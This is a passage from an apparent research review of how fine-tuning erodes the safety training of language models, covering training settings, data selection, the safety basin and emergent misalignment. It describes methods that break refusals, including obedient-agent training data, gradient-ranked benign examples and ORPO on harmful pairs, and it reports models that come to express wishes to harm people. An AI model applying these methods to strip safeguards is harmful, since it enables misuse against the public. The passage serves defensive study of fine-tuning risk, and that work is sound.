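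This recipe also damaged the model's other abilities. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the 25 steps and to 28.0% after the longer run. Guessing would score about 25%. Guo and colleagues stress that safety fell much further than knowledge, which is true of the short run, but a developer who checked MMLU would probably have rejected the recipe before testing for safety.

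With LoRA, Llama's ASR was 2.4% after training on the same 100 examples for about 20 steps, slightly below where it started. With 5,000 examples, it was 44.8%. So Llama had a harmless early phase only when trained with LoRA. The LoRA runs used a higher learning rate (2 × 10⁻⁴ against 5 × 10⁻⁵), but the two rates are not comparable because the LoRA rate applies only to the added matrices, whose combined effect starts at zero.

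Data designed to break a model's safety can do so even faster. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations, none with toxic content, in which the assistant takes on the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on all ten at once, so each epoch was a single step, and the harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 54.2% after three steps. The test requests addressed the model as this agent, which surely raised the rate. This was an attack rather than benign fine-tuning, but it shows that three steps at an ordinary learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁵) can be enough to compromise safety.

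### One epoch of Alpaca

The best-known evidence on learning rate and batch size also comes from Qi and colleagues. In 2023 they removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca, leaving about 50,000, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the rest for one epoch. They trained all the weights and tested every combination of two learning rates and four batch sizes. The harmfulness rate was 0.3%, or one request in 330, before fine-tuning, and the table shows the rate afterwards. The step counts and the products of learning rate and steps are calculated from the size of the dataset.

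| Batch size | Steps | Harmfulness rate at 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate × steps | Harmfulness rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,125 | 23.6% | 0.063 | 46.4% | 0.156 |
| 32 | 1,563 | 20.6% | 0.031 | 37.9% | 0.078 |
| 64 | 782 | 15.8% | 0.016 | 31.5% | 0.039 |
| 128 | 391 | 16.1% | 0.008 | 34.2% | 0.020 |

All eight models were trained on the same examples once, so their training budgets were identical when counted in examples or tokens. Yet the most harmful model was about three times as harmful as the least harmful one.

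Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 raised the harmfulness rate by a third to a half. That works out to an increase of about 70% per doubling of the learning rate and about 12% per halving of the batch size. The small reversals between batch sizes 64 and 128 are probably noise, since with 330 requests the margin of error is about four percentage points at a rate of 16% and five at a rate of 34%.

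The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is the obvious candidate for a single measure of how much training a model has had. Qi and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each weight's update so that it is rarely much larger than the learning rate. The product is therefore roughly the furthest any weight could move if every step pushed it in the same direction.

It fails on this table. Take the run with the lower learning rate and a batch size of 16:

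$$0.00002 \times 3{,}125 = 0.0625.$$

Now take the run with the higher learning rate and a batch size of 128:

$$0.00005 \times 391 \approx 0.0196.$$

The first run took eight times as many steps as the second, and its weights could have moved about three times as far. But its harmfulness rate was lower, at 23.6% compared with 34.2%. The 10.6-point difference exceeds the margin of error of about seven points.

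In practice, successive steps partly cancel out. If their directions were completely random, the distance moved would grow with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. That product is nearly equal for the two runs, at 0.0011 and 0.0010, but it still puts them in the wrong order. Step size therefore seems to matter beyond its contribution to the total distance. Qi and colleagues suggest that large and unstable updates push the model further from its safety training, which fits the table, though they did not measure how far the weights had moved.

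The results for longer training support the same conclusion. With the officially recommended settings (a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128), Llama's harmfulness rate was 16.1% after one epoch, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five. These differences are within the margin of error, so Llama evidently lost no more safety after the first epoch. The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in the first epoch, then fell to 23.0% by the fifth. The paper's explanation for the fall is that overfitting also makes the model worse at answering harmful requests.

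The epoch results also suggest that small batches did more harm for some reason other than the extra steps they require. Five epochs with a batch size of 128 take about 1,955 steps, more than the 1,563 steps of one epoch with a batch size of 32, yet the five-epoch run had a rate of 13.0%, against 20.6% for the small-batch run. Small batches may do more damage because a gradient averaged over fewer examples is noisier. The comparison is imperfect because the five-epoch run repeated its examples, while the small-batch run used each only once.

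LoRA offered no protection here. After one epoch of Alpaca with a batch size of 16, the LoRA model had a harmfulness rate of 25.2%, compared with 23.6% when all the weights were trained with the same batch size. Full training had a lower rate, 16.1%, in a run with a different batch size, so most of the gap between that run and the LoRA run disappears when the batch sizes match. The result is consistent with a later experiment by Guo and colleagues, in which LoRA began to fail with far fewer than the 50,000 examples used here.

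### How much safety better settings can save

If the training settings cause much of the safety loss, better settings should avoid it. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly, a set of about 14,400 instructions and answers written by Databricks employees. The model then answered 83 of the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark (15.96%) with the paper's default settings, and 24 (4.62%) with the best settings found. When the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca instead, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 18.46% to 8.08%.

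The researchers varied the learning rate from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the batch size from 16 to 256. A model trained at a low learning rate can look safe only because it has learned very little. To rule this out, they trained with the gentler settings for more epochs and compared usefulness as well as safety. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations from 1 to 10, the model trained with tuned settings scored 4.89 and the one trained with default settings scored 4.46.

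Accumulating gradients over more batches lowered the ASR. In gradient accumulation, the training program adds up the gradients from several batches before it changes the weights. Developers mainly use it when a large batch does not fit in memory. With the default of 16 examples per batch, accumulating over 20 batches means 320 examples per update and 45 updates per epoch instead of 900. This is mathematically almost the same as using a larger batch, so the result is further evidence about batch size, not a separate effect.

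The table compares several ways of training Llama on Dolly. LoRA appears again, along with gradient clipping, which limits the size of the gradient at each step. The last row is a form of weight averaging.

| Method | ASR, direct requests | ASR, jailbreaks | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5 |
| Best settings | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8 |
| LoRA | 3.7% | 44.4% | 73.3 |
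| Gradient clipping | 9.6% | 50.0% | 73.3 |
| Weight averaging | 2.5% | 37.3% | 80.0 |

Tuning the settings worked much better for direct requests than for jailbreaks, where the tuned model still failed almost half the time. It also did worse on harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, so the claim that usefulness stayed the same holds for MT-Bench but not for this test.

Kim and colleagues describe their default settings as the ones from 2023, but they used 16 examples per step, whereas Qi and colleagues used 128 in their main experiments. On the same 520 requests, also scored by searching for refusal phrases, the 2023 Alpaca model had an ASR of 5.2%, compared with 18.46% for Kim and colleagues' default Alpaca model and 8.08% for their tuned one. Most of the improvement on Alpaca may therefore come from undoing the effect of a small batch. This strengthens the case that settings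 matter, but it weakens the suggestion that earlier work exaggerated the danger by optimising badly, because the official recipe was already about as safe as the tuned one on this test. The 16.1% rate that the official recipe produced in 2023 came from different requests and a different scoring method.

### The safety basin

A common explanation for these results is that an aligned model sits in a "safety basin". The idea comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, who added random changes to the weights of four open models and measured the ASR. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\hat{d}$ for a random direction and $\alpha$ for the size of the change, they plotted

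$$f(\alpha) = \mathrm{ASR}(\theta + \alpha \hat{d}).$$

They scaled the direction separately in each layer, so that $\alpha = 0.1$ moves every layer by a tenth of its own size. Small changes left the ASR the same, but beyond some distance it rose almost in a single step. Capabilities instead declined gradually from the starting point outwards. *AsFT* (2025) defines the basin as the set of changes, within fixed limits along two random directions, for which the ASR stays below a chosen threshold.

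The width of the basin differs between models even when they look equally safe. On the full AdvBench set, the four models had ASRs between 0.2% and 2.5%, so an ordinary safety test before fine-tuning would barely have distinguished them. When Peng and colleagues averaged each model's safety over changes to its weights of up to half their size, Llama 3 8B was the most robust, followed by Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

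On this account, whether a run has a harmless early phase depends on how quickly it reaches the edge. A run with a high learning rate reaches it in a few steps, while one with a low rate may never do so. In support of this, Kim and colleagues found that random noise destroyed their models' safety at a level where usefulness was declining only slowly, and that fine-tuned models with weights further from the original tended to have higher attack success rates.

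Measuring the basin with random noise would overestimate how much fine-tuning a model can take before it becomes unsafe. In the noise test, safety disappeared when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.004 per weight. The three-step attack with the obedient agent could have moved each weight by only about 3 × 0.00005, or 0.00015, which is less than a twentieth as much. Training can evidently leave the basin with a much smaller change to the weights than random noise needs. This makes sense because a gradient points in a direction that changes the model's answers, while most random directions have little effect.

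Distance alone does not explain the results either. Kim and colleagues also tried $\ell_2$ regularisation, a penalty on large changes to the weights. It reduced the ASR on Dolly only from 15.96% to 14.42% and made no difference on Alpaca. A stronger penalty might have lowered the ASR more, but usefulness had already fallen and would probably have fallen further.

The sharp edge is also hard to reconcile with the Alpaca table. If safety vanished all at once, we would expect harmfulness rates near zero or near their maximum, not 16%, 24%, 34% and 46%. The most likely explanation is that safety fails at different points for different requests. Qi and colleagues found that requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the first that models complied with after benign fine-tuning.

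### Averaging the weights

The lowest ASR that Kim and colleagues reached without badly hurting usefulness came from averaging weights during training. The method keeps a second copy of the weights and updates it after each step:

$$\theta^{\mathrm{EMA}}_t = \eta\,\theta^{\mathrm{EMA}}_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after step $t$, and $\eta$ sets how much of the old average remains. The average is called an exponential moving average (EMA) because the influence of older weights shrinks exponentially. With $\eta = 0.25$, the ASR on Dolly was 2.70% and the MT-Bench score was 4.33, close to the 4.46 of ordinary fine-tuning. With $\eta = 0.4$, the ASR was zero, but the MT-Bench score dropped to 3.29.

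The formula does not support the paper's explanation that the average retains the safety of the original model. With $\eta = 0.25$, the newest weights make up 75% of the average and those from one step earlier about 19%. After five steps, the original model's share is $0.25^5$, or about 0.1%, and a run on Dolly takes hundreds of steps. The averaged model would therefore be almost identical to the current one.

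Two of their other results are also hard to reconcile with the formula. With $\eta = 0.01$, the average consists of 99% current weights, yet the ASR was 10.2% instead of 16.0%. When they updated the average only every tenth step, the ASR rose to 12.7%. Less frequent updates should leave the average further behind the training run and closer to the original model, so one would expect it to be safer.

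Perhaps the code mixed the original weights back in at every step. With $\eta = 0.25$, this would keep the model within about three steps' distance of where it began. That would preserve safety, but it is less clear how a model kept so close to its original weights could learn much from Dolly. The method also worked on Alpaca, where the ASR fell from 18.46% to 3.08%, and on Qwen and Phi models with about 3 billion parameters. The benefit looks real, but the published formula does not explain it, and a team that implemented the formula as written might see no benefit.

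### The ORCA exception

The same kind of training caused almost no erosion with ORCA, a large collection of instructions with detailed explanations as answers. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on samples from this dataset. The ASR was zero with 15,000 examples and 0.19%, or one request out of 520, with 50,000. At 16 examples per step, one epoch on the larger sample takes about 3,125 steps, more than three times as many as training on Dolly, which led to 83 harmful answers. The models trained on ORCA also scored higher on MT-Bench than the one trained on Dolly, so they had not simply failed to learn.

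Kim and colleagues consider the explanation that ORCA resembles safety data. They compared each dataset with a set of safety examples using centred kernel alignment, a measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1. ORCA scored 0.013, Alpaca 0.005 and Dolly 0.002. The scores only partly match the damage each dataset did, since Alpaca did slightly more than Dolly despite being more similar to the safety examples. All three scores are also close to zero, and Kim and colleagues doubt that similarity is the full explanation.

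One possible simpler explanation is that ORCA may contain some refusals. Qi and colleagues removed such examples from Alpaca and Dolly, while Kim and colleagues report no such filter for ORCA. A small number can matter. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 21.8%.

The scoring may also have made ORCA look safer than it was. It counted an answer as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that included "illegal", "unethical" and "As an AI". A model that has learned to write long explanations has more chances to use one of these phrases while still giving harmful advice. Qi and colleagues saw this happen with a model that explained how to attack a website and then added that doing so was illegal. For Dolly and Alpaca, Kim and colleagues also had a language model grade the answers, but they report no such grades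 for ORCA. Without them, ORCA's zero suggests a large difference between the datasets, but the exact size is uncertain.

### Cautious settings and well-aligned models

An earlier study of fine-tuning on specific tasks concluded that users were unlikely to make a model harmful by accident. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *DataRx* that the earlier study understated the risk because it used low learning rates and models with strong safety training. They fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including maths, medical questions, programming and translation. Every run used LoRA and lasted one epoch, or about 7,000 to 10,000 examples, with a learning rate of either 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 2 × 10⁻⁴.

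The higher learning rate reduced safety substantially more in all three models and on most tasks. It usually also gave better task accuracy, so a user who picks a learning rate by accuracy alone will tend to pick the more harmful one.

The table shows the ASR after training at the higher rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, and the ASR of each original model on only one of these sets, so the columns are not directly comparable.

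| Model | Before training, one set | After training, average of seven tasks | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 20.2% | 14.0–31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.5% | 19.1% | 15.6–21.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.5% | 78.8% | 67.5–90.3% |

Mistral started out far less safe than the other two models and lost a substantial amount of safety even at the lower learning rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that weak initial safety makes a model more fragile. This is plausible, and it agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that Mistral had a narrower basin than either Llama model. But it rests on a single weak model, which differs from the other two in more than its safety training. The evidence on learning rates is stronger because it comes from comparing each model with itself at different rates.

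The effect of a task also varied between models. GSM8K was the most harmful of the seven tasks for Llama and the least harmful for Qwen. A learning rate that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another, even on the same data.

### Learning rates and the tie between objectives

High learning rates can damage safety early even when objectives differ little in short runs, because the amount of safety a run loses is separate from whether that loss depends on the objective. The six-objective experiment also used mild training settings, LoRA with the lower of the two learning rates that Zhang and colleagues compared. After its shortest runs, the models had probably not changed enough for differences between objectives to appear.

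The experiment kept the learning rate fixed, so it doesn't show when the objectives would separate at a different one. With a rate ten times as high, they might separate within a few dozen steps, or all six models might lose most of their safety so quickly that they tied again, this time at a high ASR. The number of steps before the objectives separate is therefore specific to a learning rate, batch size and starting model, and a team that changes any of these should measure it again.

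A short run is much better for choosing a learning rate than for choosing an objective. After 391 steps on Alpaca, results for the two learning rates that Qi and colleagues tested differed by 18 points, and detecting that gap would take fewer than 50 harmful requests. The largest gap between objectives in the GSM8K averages was under five points, which would take about 290 requests to detect.

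## How do the choice and amount of data change the onset?

The choice of training data can make a model lose safety earlier, by as much as a high learning rate can. Two sets of 100 harmless examples, selected by ranking the same data and used with the same settings, led to attack success rates (ASR) more than 40 percentage points apart after five steps. More data does not always do more damage, because the added examples may be less harmful than the first ones. With openly harmful data, the training objective that looks safer can change with the amount of data.

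### Harmless examples that break safety

The search for the most damaging benign examples began with He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?* They compared gradients, which show how training on an example would change the weights. Suppose one training step with learning rate $\eta$ uses example $z$ and changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The loss on another example $z'$ then falls by roughly

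$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla\ell(z';\theta), \nabla\ell(z;\theta)\rangle.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning $z$ also makes the model better at producing $z'$. A recipe could therefore make harmful answers more likely if its gradient happens to resemble theirs. He and colleagues took ten harmful requests, once with harmful answers and once with refusals, and scored each benign example by

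$$\langle g(z), g_{harm}\rangle - \langle g(z), g_{safe}\rangle,$$

where $g_{harm}$ and $g_{safe}$ are the average gradients for the harmful answers and the refusals. They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, where a model usually shows whether it will refuse.

The second term is essential because similarity to harmful data is a poor guide by itself. Without that term, the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did about as much damage as the 100 highest-ranked ones (ASRs of 53.1% and 46.6%, respectively).

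The table shows the average ASR of Llama 2 7B Chat over five runs. The ASR was 0% before fine-tuning. The step counts are calculated from the batch sizes.

| Training data | Steps | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples | 25 | 3.8% |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 25 | 13.0% |
| The random examples, with answers rewritten as lists | 25 | 55.5% |
| 100 maths examples from Alpaca | 25 | 56.3% |
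| 100 highest-ranked Alpaca examples | 25 | 66.5% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 25 | 65.8% |
| All of Alpaca | about 391 | 34.6% |

Training on the highest-ranked benign examples damaged safety as much as training on openly harmful ones. It did about twice as much damage as training on the whole dataset, which took about sixteen times as many steps. Batch size may explain part of the difference from the full dataset, because small batches tend to do more harm and the batch size was 20 for the small sets and 128 for the full one.

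Most of the damage came within the first five steps. In a separate test, He and colleagues stopped training after one epoch, or five steps, and the ASR was already 48.8% with the highest-ranked examples and 7.3% with the lowest-ranked ones. Twenty more steps changed these figures only to 54.8% and 6.5%. The two datasets had therefore separated within five steps, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues saw objectives separate only after an estimated 500 to 1,000. Vennemeyer and colleagues used much gentler settings, so we can't compare the importance of data and objective from these two figures.

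Many of the highest-ranked examples were lists or maths problems. The rewritten answers in the table are the best evidence that format matters, because the ASR rose from 13.0% to 55.5% while the questions and the substance of the answers stayed the same. He et al. suggest that such data teaches the model to open with something like "1." instead of an apology. If refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens, a few training steps could be enough to disrupt it.

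The ASR also varies with which random examples are used. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, it averaged 13.0%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. On Llama 3 8B the mean was 25.9%, far below the 75.4% that Guo and colleagues measured on Llama 3.1 8B after 25 steps on 100 Alpaca examples. The models and tests differ, but the gap is a good reason not to treat any one set of 100 examples as typical of its dataset.

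GSM8K, the maths dataset used in several of the experiments on objectives, is one of the riskier benign datasets for Llama 2. Training on 100 random GSM8K problems produced an ASR of 41.0%. The lowest-ranked 100 produced an ASR of 19.4% and nearly the same maths accuracy (19.2% against 21.0%). Both ASRs varied by more than 15 points between runs, so the benefit of choosing safer problems is uncertain.

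### Outliers and dilution

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found damaging examples without any harmful ones for comparison. They looked for outliers, on the theory that an aligned model has learned to stay within a familiar range of safe text and that unusual examples push it out. Their starting point was self-influence, which is the squared length of an example's own gradient:

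$$\mathrm{SelfInf}(z) = \langle \nabla\ell(z;\theta), \nabla\ell(z;\theta)\rangle.$$

More than 90% of the examples this picked had very short answers, such as the number of strings on a violin. Models trained on them stopped refusing but also replied in a word or two, which limits the harm they can do. Guan and colleagues therefore added a term for the length of the answer in tokens:

$$\mathrm{Score}(z) = \ln(\mathrm{SelfInf}(z)+1) + \ln(\mathrm{length}+1).$$

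Take a one-token answer with a self-influence of 1,000,000 and a 100-token answer with a self-influence of 100,000. The short one scores 13.8 + 0.7 = 14.5 and the long one 11.5 + 4.6 = 16.1, so the long one now ranks higher. (Guan and colleagues reject multiplying the two quantities because self-influence would dominate. But a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so their score gives almost the same ranking as multiplication would.)

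They trained Llama 2 7B Chat for 25 steps on 100 examples and scored its answers on Qi and colleagues' scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 1.18 before training. It was 1.13 after training on random examples from Alpaca and 1.21 after training on random examples from Dolly, but 3.47 or 3.71 after training on the selected ones. With these settings, whether the model had a harmless early phase depended on which 100 examples it was trained on.

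Guan and colleagues then varied how many examples they took from the top of the Dolly ranking. Harmfulness peaked at about 50 to 100 examples and declined gradually as they added more. They attribute the decline to dilution, since a larger share of what the model learns from lower-ranked examples is unrelated to harm. This fits the average harmfulness of only 1.61 after training on all of Dolly.

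Each point on the curve is a separate model trained on a different dataset, so the decline does not show a model recovering during training. If all the runs lasted five epochs, those on larger datasets also took more steps, so the number of steps and the average rank of the examples changed together. Training on only the top 100 examples for as many steps as a larger dataset would separate the two effects. Dilution would be the right explanation if the model stayed harmful, but if it became safer, the extra training would be at least partly responsible.

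Even when diluted to 1% of a set of 2,000 examples from Dolly, the selected examples made the model clearly more harmful than random examples alone did, especially with small batches. One likely reason is that a single outlier makes up more of the gradient in a small batch.

Later training on ordinary data did not undo the damage either. Guan and colleagues trained a model on 100 selected examples and then on 2,000 clinical questions for one epoch (125 steps at their batch size of 16). The final harmfulness score was 3.39 with a second-stage learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.78 with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.31 for a model that skipped the first stage. A developer who starts from someone else's fine-tuned model could inherit damage that their own data would not have caused.

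Adding as few as five safety examples to the selected examples lowered harmfulness. Adding more helped if they contained explicit refusals, but adding more neutral ones sometimes made the model slightly worse. This makes it more plausible that a few refusals in ORCA could explain why the dataset did so little harm.

### A possible crossover between SFT and ORPO

With openly harmful training data, the number of examples may change which objective damages safety more. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 13 to 390 harmful examples (one to thirty in each of 13 categories) and tested them on 1,900 unsafe questions. The paper's "LoRA" method is SFT with a LoRA adapter. The DPO and ORPO runs also trained adapters, so they differ from the SFT runs mainly in their objectives.

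SFT did the most damage at the smallest data size. Thirteen harmful examples were enough for SFT to make Llama 3.1, GLM-4 and Mistral much less safe, and the effect levelled off at about 65. With ORPO, the harm rose more gradually but ended higher. The order of the two methods appears to reverse somewhere between 13 and 390 examples, which would be a crossover in safety itself. ORPO would wrongly appear harder to abuse in a test with only 13 harmful examples.

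Gemma 2 showed no such reversal. SFT barely affected it at any size, while ORPO made it unsafe.

The crossover is measured in examples and may not hold for training steps. If every run made the same number of passes through its data, a run with 390 examples took about thirty times as many steps as a run with 13, so ORPO might have needed more updates rather than more varied examples. The paper's account of DPO is also inconsistent, placing it in the second most harmful group of methods in the main comparison but calling it "largely ineffective" when the amount of data varies. The broad contrast between SFT and ORPO seems more reliable than the exact order of all six methods.

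ORPO's strength here comes from its loss function. In these pairs, the preferred response was harmful and the rejected one was a refusal. The SFT term trained the model to give the harmful answer, and the contrast term made refusals less likely. Refusals are easy to suppress because they resemble each other. DPO has only the contrast term, which can discourage refusal without training a clear alternative. The researchers decoded Gemma's intermediate layers as it processed one violent request. After DPO, they found hesitant words such as "not" and "sure". After ORPO, they found words for ways to carry out the violence. One prompt is only an illustration, but the result is consistent with how the methods performed.

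The same loss helped safety when the preferred responses were safe, as in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues and the GSM8K curves of Vennemeyer and colleagues. ORPO also started slowly on GSM8K, so it may take longer to learn a preference and then learn it more thoroughly, whether the preferred responses are safe or unsafe.

DPO repaired damaged models better than ORPO did, but somewhat reduced their general ability. The paper's explanation for DPO's advantage is that safe answers vary much more than refusals do, so ORPO's imitation of particular answers generalises less well. Further safety training, though its data had safe content, made Gemma less safe in some cases where the earlier attempt to damage it had failed.

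### When emergent misalignment begins

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow harmful or faulty task. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and its answers to unrelated questions then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people. A model can become misaligned in this way and still refuse harmful requests as often as before, so a team that measures only attack success rate (ASR) may miss it.

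The most detailed evidence on when misalignment begins comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026). They trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, using LoRA and a batch size of 128, and tested checkpoints during training. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model graded the results. A model counted as misaligned only if it scored significantly worse than the same model trained on secure code, to control for the general effect of fine-tuning.

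Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. The table lists every run in which a model became misaligned.

| Model | Run | Last safe step, of 40 | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 97% |
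| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared, which is why Schreiber and Goldstein call it a product of overtraining. The onset was late relative to learning the task, but not necessarily late in the run. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it came after only a fifth of the run. The last safe step is the last one without a statistically significant difference, so a larger test might place the onset earlier.

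Changing the training data shifted the onset considerably. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task. Stopping early could not prevent this without giving up more than a tenth of the task. They attribute the difference from insecure code to content, because bad medical advice is much closer to their test's questions about harm. Some of the early misalignment may therefore be what the models were trained to do, rather than an unexpected generalisation from it.

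The onset also depends on the metric. In the second run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base on insecure code, the general alignment score stayed safe until step 36, but answers on a truthfulness test had begun to get worse by about step 3.

### How much bad data it takes

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for a threshold by fixing the number of examples at 6,000 and changing the share that was incorrect. Misalignment appeared at a threshold somewhere between 25% and 75% (1,500 to 4,500 incorrect examples). An internal feature associated with a misaligned persona was already active at 5% (300 examples), when the behavioural score was still zero. A behavioural score that stays flat with few incorrect examples may therefore miss an internal change that matters when there are more.

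The wide range, from 25% to 75%, suggests that there is no universal threshold. Some bad examples also have more effect than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used data attribution, which estimates the effect of each training example on a model's behaviour, to find the pieces of bad advice that contribute most to misalignment. Two datasets with the same share of bad advice could therefore produce different amounts of misbehaviour.

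Some misalignment may arise without bad data. *Position* (2026) trained models to have either unusual aesthetic preferences or a taste for scatological content. On eight open questions, 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers counted as misaligned, about the same as the 4.0% that an earlier study found after training on insecure code. An answer counted if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers choose such cut-offs. If a model's answers worsen gradually, a lower alignment cut-off will make misalignment appear to begin later.

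### Is there a sharp transition?

Early work on small models suggested that the switch to misalignment might be abrupt and visible inside the model. Turner and colleagues (2025) studied "model organisms", models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can examine it. They trained only a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. If such a transition occurred reliably, developers could watch for it and stop training in time.

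Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce it. They trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and in other runs reversed the order. To detect sudden turns in training, they compared the adapter's weights $v_t$ at step $t$ with those five steps earlier and later:

$$\cos(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t).$$

A value of −1 means the weights are moving in a straight line, and +1 means they have reversed direction. Rao and colleagues saw one spike, at about step 200 of the first phase. The spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not return when they misaligned the model again. In later phases the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming safer or less safe.

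Their other main finding was an artefact of the data. At first, five training steps on safe advice, or 40 examples, seemed to cure the model, and further training on risky advice no longer affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after they matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. They conclude that length also largely explained the fast cure, although their description of the matched runs shows more clearly that the model lost its resistance than that the cure became slower.

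This casts some doubt on other reports of quick recovery. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 35 steps on correct health data reduced misalignment to 0.5%. That may be a real effect, but answer length would have to be ruled out as a cause. The persona feature is a different internal signal from the adapter's weights, so the failure to find a turning point in the weights does not count against it. That result also comes from one model and mainly one dataset. Still, a developer could not rely on a sudden turn in the weights to warn that misalignment is about to begin.

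### Removing the most harmful examples

If a minority of examples causes much of the harm, removing them should make a model safer. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 939,343 examples in the Tülu 3 dataset. The researchers compared each example's gradient with those of 43,469 unsafe responses and removed the 20% of examples that matched best. They call the remaining data SafeTulu.

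Full gradients for so many examples would take a lot of compute, so Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, calculated gradients only for its last four blocks of layers, and stored them in compressed form. Processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight GPUs. They then trained four larger models and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a request, makes the model comply. The table shows the average ASR over three training runs.

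| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu was safer in every case, and random removal did not have the same effect, so the benefit came from the choice of examples. Scores for general ability changed little. The improvement is modest compared with the effects of the hand-picked sets of 100. This is as expected, because a model trained on the worst examples sees only those, while in a normal run they are spread among hundreds of thousands of others. Removing the same share of examples using the score from He and colleagues worked less well than SafeTulu on all four models, so a method that finds the worst 100 examples will not necessarily find the worst 188,000.

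Removing more data helped only up to a point. For Llama 3.2 1B, the ASR fell from 38.0% with no removal to 35.0% at 5%, 33.7% at 10% and 30.3% at 20%, then rose to 39.0% at 40%. Reddy and colleagues suspect that filtering eventually removes data that supports safety. In support of this, the 20% filter had already removed about 40% of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two parts of the dataset meant for safety training. The filter may remove this data because the gradients partly reflect the topic, and unsafe responses and refusals often concern the same topics.

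The method may be less useful against emergent misalignment. A developer would need the warning before training, but in a Mistral model, gradients distinguished insecure from secure examples only after training on insecure code had misaligned the model. After that training, the insecure example in a random pair of one insecure and one secure example had the higher score 86.5% of the time. Before it, the figure was 43.1%, slightly worse than chance.

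Reddy and colleagues report only one training length, 2,297 steps of 128 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 600 million tokens in total. They varied the share of data removed but not the training budget, so we don't know whether SafeTulu prevents part of the safety loss or only delays it. If it only delays the loss, a longer run on SafeTulu would eventually reach the ASR of the unfiltered run. Testing several checkpoints from both runs would show whether the gap in ASR was growing or closing by step 2,297, and training both for longer would show whether the gap lasts.

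## Does safety keep falling as training continues?

A method that only delays a loss of safety is of little use if safety keeps falling for as long as training lasts. Safety does keep falling in some experiments, but in others it levels off, as it did for Llama 2 after the first epoch in Qi and colleagues' Alpaca runs, or falls and then recovers. One experiment from 2026 found that safety recovered, while another from that year found that it kept falling in some of the same models. The amount of training may explain much of the difference.

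### Recovery over five epochs

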